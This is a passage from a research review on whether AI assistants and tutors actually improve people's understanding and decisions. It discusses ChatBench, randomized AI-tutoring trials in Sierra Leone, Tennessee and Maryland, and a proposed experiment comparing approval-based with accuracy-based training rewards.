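Besides always being too high, the simulated patients' scores did little to identify the cases that give people trouble. Their accuracy in choosing care for a given case only weakly predicted people's accuracy, and their accuracy in naming conditions was unrelated to people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. Ten copies of one model reading the same case probably report similar symptoms and draw similar conclusions, whereas people differ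 in both.

Licensing-exam questions were no better a guide to how well people did with a model's help. For some cases, a model answered more than 80% of the related exam questions correctly, but fewer than 20% of the people using it got the case right.

### Separating the user's phrasing from the user's judgment

Thirty transcripts are too few to estimate how often each side is responsible for a failure. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected thousands of conversations about 396 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, such as which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 could not round to 500 to the nearest hundred. For each question, they recorded how people did alone, how GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did alone over 50 attempts, and how people did after chatting with one of the models. The main study had 650 participants, who earned a small bonus for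 each correct answer.

To separate the effect of users' phrasing from that of their judgment, Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which the user submitted a wrong answer to a question that the model had answered correctly in all 50 attempts when given the full question. If the model had given the right answer in the conversation, the user must have overlooked or rejected it. Otherwise, the likely cause of the error was what the user had typed.

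| What the model told users who answered wrongly | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 36% | 23% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |

In 69% of these conversations with GPT-4o, the user's first message was not a close rewording of the question. Users often asked something related but left out information the model needed.

The separation is imperfect. Suppose a user asks only how rounding to the nearest hundred works. GPT-4o explains it correctly without choosing among the four numbers, and the user then chooses the wrong one. This counts as "no clear answer", although both the user's phrasing and the user's judgment contributed to the mistake. Researchers could separate the two more cleanly by showing some users the model's answer to the full question, because any mistakes those users still made would be mistakes of judgment.

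In at least half of the failures in the medical trial, the model had mentioned something correct, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's failures here. The difference is plausible because a maths question has one answer, and the medical models usually gave a list on which most items were wrong.

Despite these failures, the conversations helped people on the whole. When people answered alone first and then with a model, 54% of their wrong answers became right and 10% of their right answers became wrong. Laban and colleagues took their 34% figure from the same experiment. It is the share of conversations in which the user gave the model the question almost word for word, the model answered, and the user submitted that answer. The share of users who gave the model the whole question may therefore have been higher.

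*ChatBench* suggests that better models may help users less than the models' own scores imply. GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama when each worked alone, but its users scored only 5 to 9 points higher than Llama's users. Current models have more medical knowledge than the 2024 medical models, which should help with choosing the right care. It could hardly help with naming conditions, where the old models already scored 95% alone. To raise users' scores there, newer models would have to ask for missing symptoms and make their conclusions easier to use. Progress on asking has been uneven, as the puzzle results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 showed.

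Better simulated users might at least make such failures easier to predict. Chang and colleagues' prompted simulator made too few of the mistakes people make and greatly overestimated how well people would do with a model. After they fine-tuned it on real conversations, the correlation between its accuracy and people's accuracy on new questions rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o.

### Tutors and tests of learning

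A user's answer minutes after a conversation reveals little about what they will remember. Trials of AI tutors test this better because students use the tutor over a long period and take exams or standardized tests. Three large randomized trials reported in 2026 had very different results.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the 48 classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of the four weekly maths lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Scores in these classrooms rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Students who were already good at maths gained most. An outside company wrote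 the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Students who were behind in maths already had daily support sessions. In randomly chosen grades, these sessions switched to practice on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy without the tutor.

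In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 students at the University of Maryland. They randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add an assistant based on GPT-4o to their course website. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those with the assistant. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5% level.

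The tutors played very different parts in these courses:

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided when to use the tutor | Teachers | Students, during required practice | Students |
| Amount of use | About 15 hours per classroom | The median student wrote to it on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Typical conversation | The tutor asked guiding questions | Students typed a word or two, or clicked a suggested prompt | Students asked for information, explanations or solutions |
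| Change in scores or grades | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 | −0.37 |

In the Sierra Leone trial, 76% of Gemini's messages asked a question that guided students towards the solution, and 2% simply gave the solution. But teachers planned the lessons, wrote the opening prompts and led the discussions, and Google describes their role as essential. The trial therefore measures the effect of this way of teaching with Gemini, not the effect of Gemini's responses alone.

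Khanmigo had similar instructions, but students seldom gave it the chance to follow them. The median student wrote to it in only 17% of the practice sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote. Better responses are unlikely to reach students who don't seek help after a mistake, so the tutor might need to start the conversation itself.

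The Maryland result is the hardest to interpret. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026), an education researcher argues that too few students used the assistant for it to have caused so large a drop. If the 15% who used it accounted for the whole drop of 0.29 standard deviations, their scores would have had to fall by about 1.9 standard deviations on average. Having the assistant available might have affected students who never opened it, for instance by making them more willing to use other AI tools. But with only 30 instructors, the two groups may also have differed by chance in how they taught or graded. The assistant also did little tutoring, since only two instructors had the mode that guides students to an answer switched on at the end of the term.

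Supervised exams measure knowledge better than course grades do. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI tools instructors had designed for their own classes raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, measured mostly on pen-and-paper exams. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of 0.06 to 0.59, but the result makes it less likely that AI tools generally harm university students' learning.

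Work that students do with an assistant's help is a poor measure of what they have learned. In a trial described in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students who got early access to an AI system scored 2.6 points higher on homework than students who did not. On a midterm without AI, they scored an estimated 2.5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

Students can also fail to notice that they have learned something, so asking them how much they have learned can miss a real gain. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to AI raised students' test scores but not their ratings of their own knowledge. The test advantage later faded, and some of the early gain may have come from students who broke the rules on the first test.

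### Why these trials cannot settle the dispute about training

The trials can show whether an assistant's knowledge reaches people, but none of them varied the training objective, so they cannot show whether per-response preference training is the cause when it does not. The medical models may have listed conditions instead of asking about symptoms because raters preferred complete answers, because the models had too little training in long conversations, or because users expected something like a search engine and typed accordingly. All of these would produce similar transcripts.

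Comparing trials does not help much, since the Sierra Leone and Maryland trials differ in the students' age, the subject, the model, its instructions and the teacher's role. Instructions alone can make a large difference. Oreopoulos and Low note that in the trial by Bastani and others, unrestricted access to GPT-4 lowered exam scores, but a version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. A developer who saw only the exam results might have blamed the model's training for lower scores that a different prompt prevented.

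Some trials come closer to isolating the effect of training. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested LearnLM, a model Google had fine-tuned for teaching, with 165 students in five UK schools. But it compared LearnLM with human tutors, not with the same model before fine-tuning, and expert tutors checked LearnLM's messages. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, to different AI models, human tutors or no tutor, and did not tell those with an AI which model they had. This is nearly the right design, but models from different companies differ in far more than what their training rewarded.

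The experiments that did vary or add a reward measured other outcomes. Liang and colleagues had shoppers choose from prewritten questions and scored them on their purchases. In CollabLLM, writers rated their own documents.

### A trial that would vary the training objective

A suitable trial would start with four copies of one model and change only the reward. All four would practise in their own conversations, with the same simulated users and for the same number of training steps. This matters because much of the gain in Gao and colleagues' experiment came from realistic practice and not from the longer reward. The four rewards would combine two choices:

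| | Reward for approval | Reward for accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Credit for the response alone** | A judge rates the response | The change in the user's accuracy right after the response |
| **Credit for what follows as well** | A judge rates the finished conversation | The change in the user's accuracy by the end of the conversation |

Comparing the rows would show whether looking ahead helps, and comparing the columns would show whether what the reward measures matters. Most existing experiments change both factors at once or test only one.

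Real people would then use the assistants without knowing which one they had. Each participant would receive private facts, such as a lease, and a goal, such as moving out as cheaply as possible. Nobody would tell them which clause mattered. Some cases would need a clarifying question and others would not, so an assistant could not do well by always asking. One additional group would use the original model, and another would use no assistant.

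After the chat closed, participants would decide what to do, estimate how likely various statements about their situation were to be true, and rate the assistant. To test whether the participant and the assistant had taken the same things as settled, the researchers would ask each of them separately the same questions about the conversation. They would also compare the assistant's account of the participant's goal with the actual goal. A month later, participants would work through a new case without help. Together, these tests would measure all three kinds of understanding, as well as the satisfaction that developers usually measure.

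By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 390 people per assistant to detect an increase from 50% to 60% in correct decisions, or about 1,560 people for the four trained assistants. That is not many more than the 1,298 people in the medical trial. At the rate Bean and colleagues paid, paying them would cost about £3,500, not including the follow-up test and the two comparison groups.

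Training is likely to cost more, because the researchers would need to train several copies of the assistant with each reward. Two copies trained on the same reward can differ by chance, and recruiting more participants does not show by how much. The researchers would need to check that the differences between rewards were larger than the differences between copies trained on the same reward.

If people learned the same amount from all four kinds of assistant, the medical result would probably be due to something other than the reward, such as the instructions or how people use a chat window. If the assistants rewarded for accuracy did better even when each response got credit only for its own effect, developers could keep rating single responses and change what the ratings measure. If only the assistants that also got credit for what followed did better, that would be the first direct evidence,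 from people's own knowledge, that training has to account for more than the next response.
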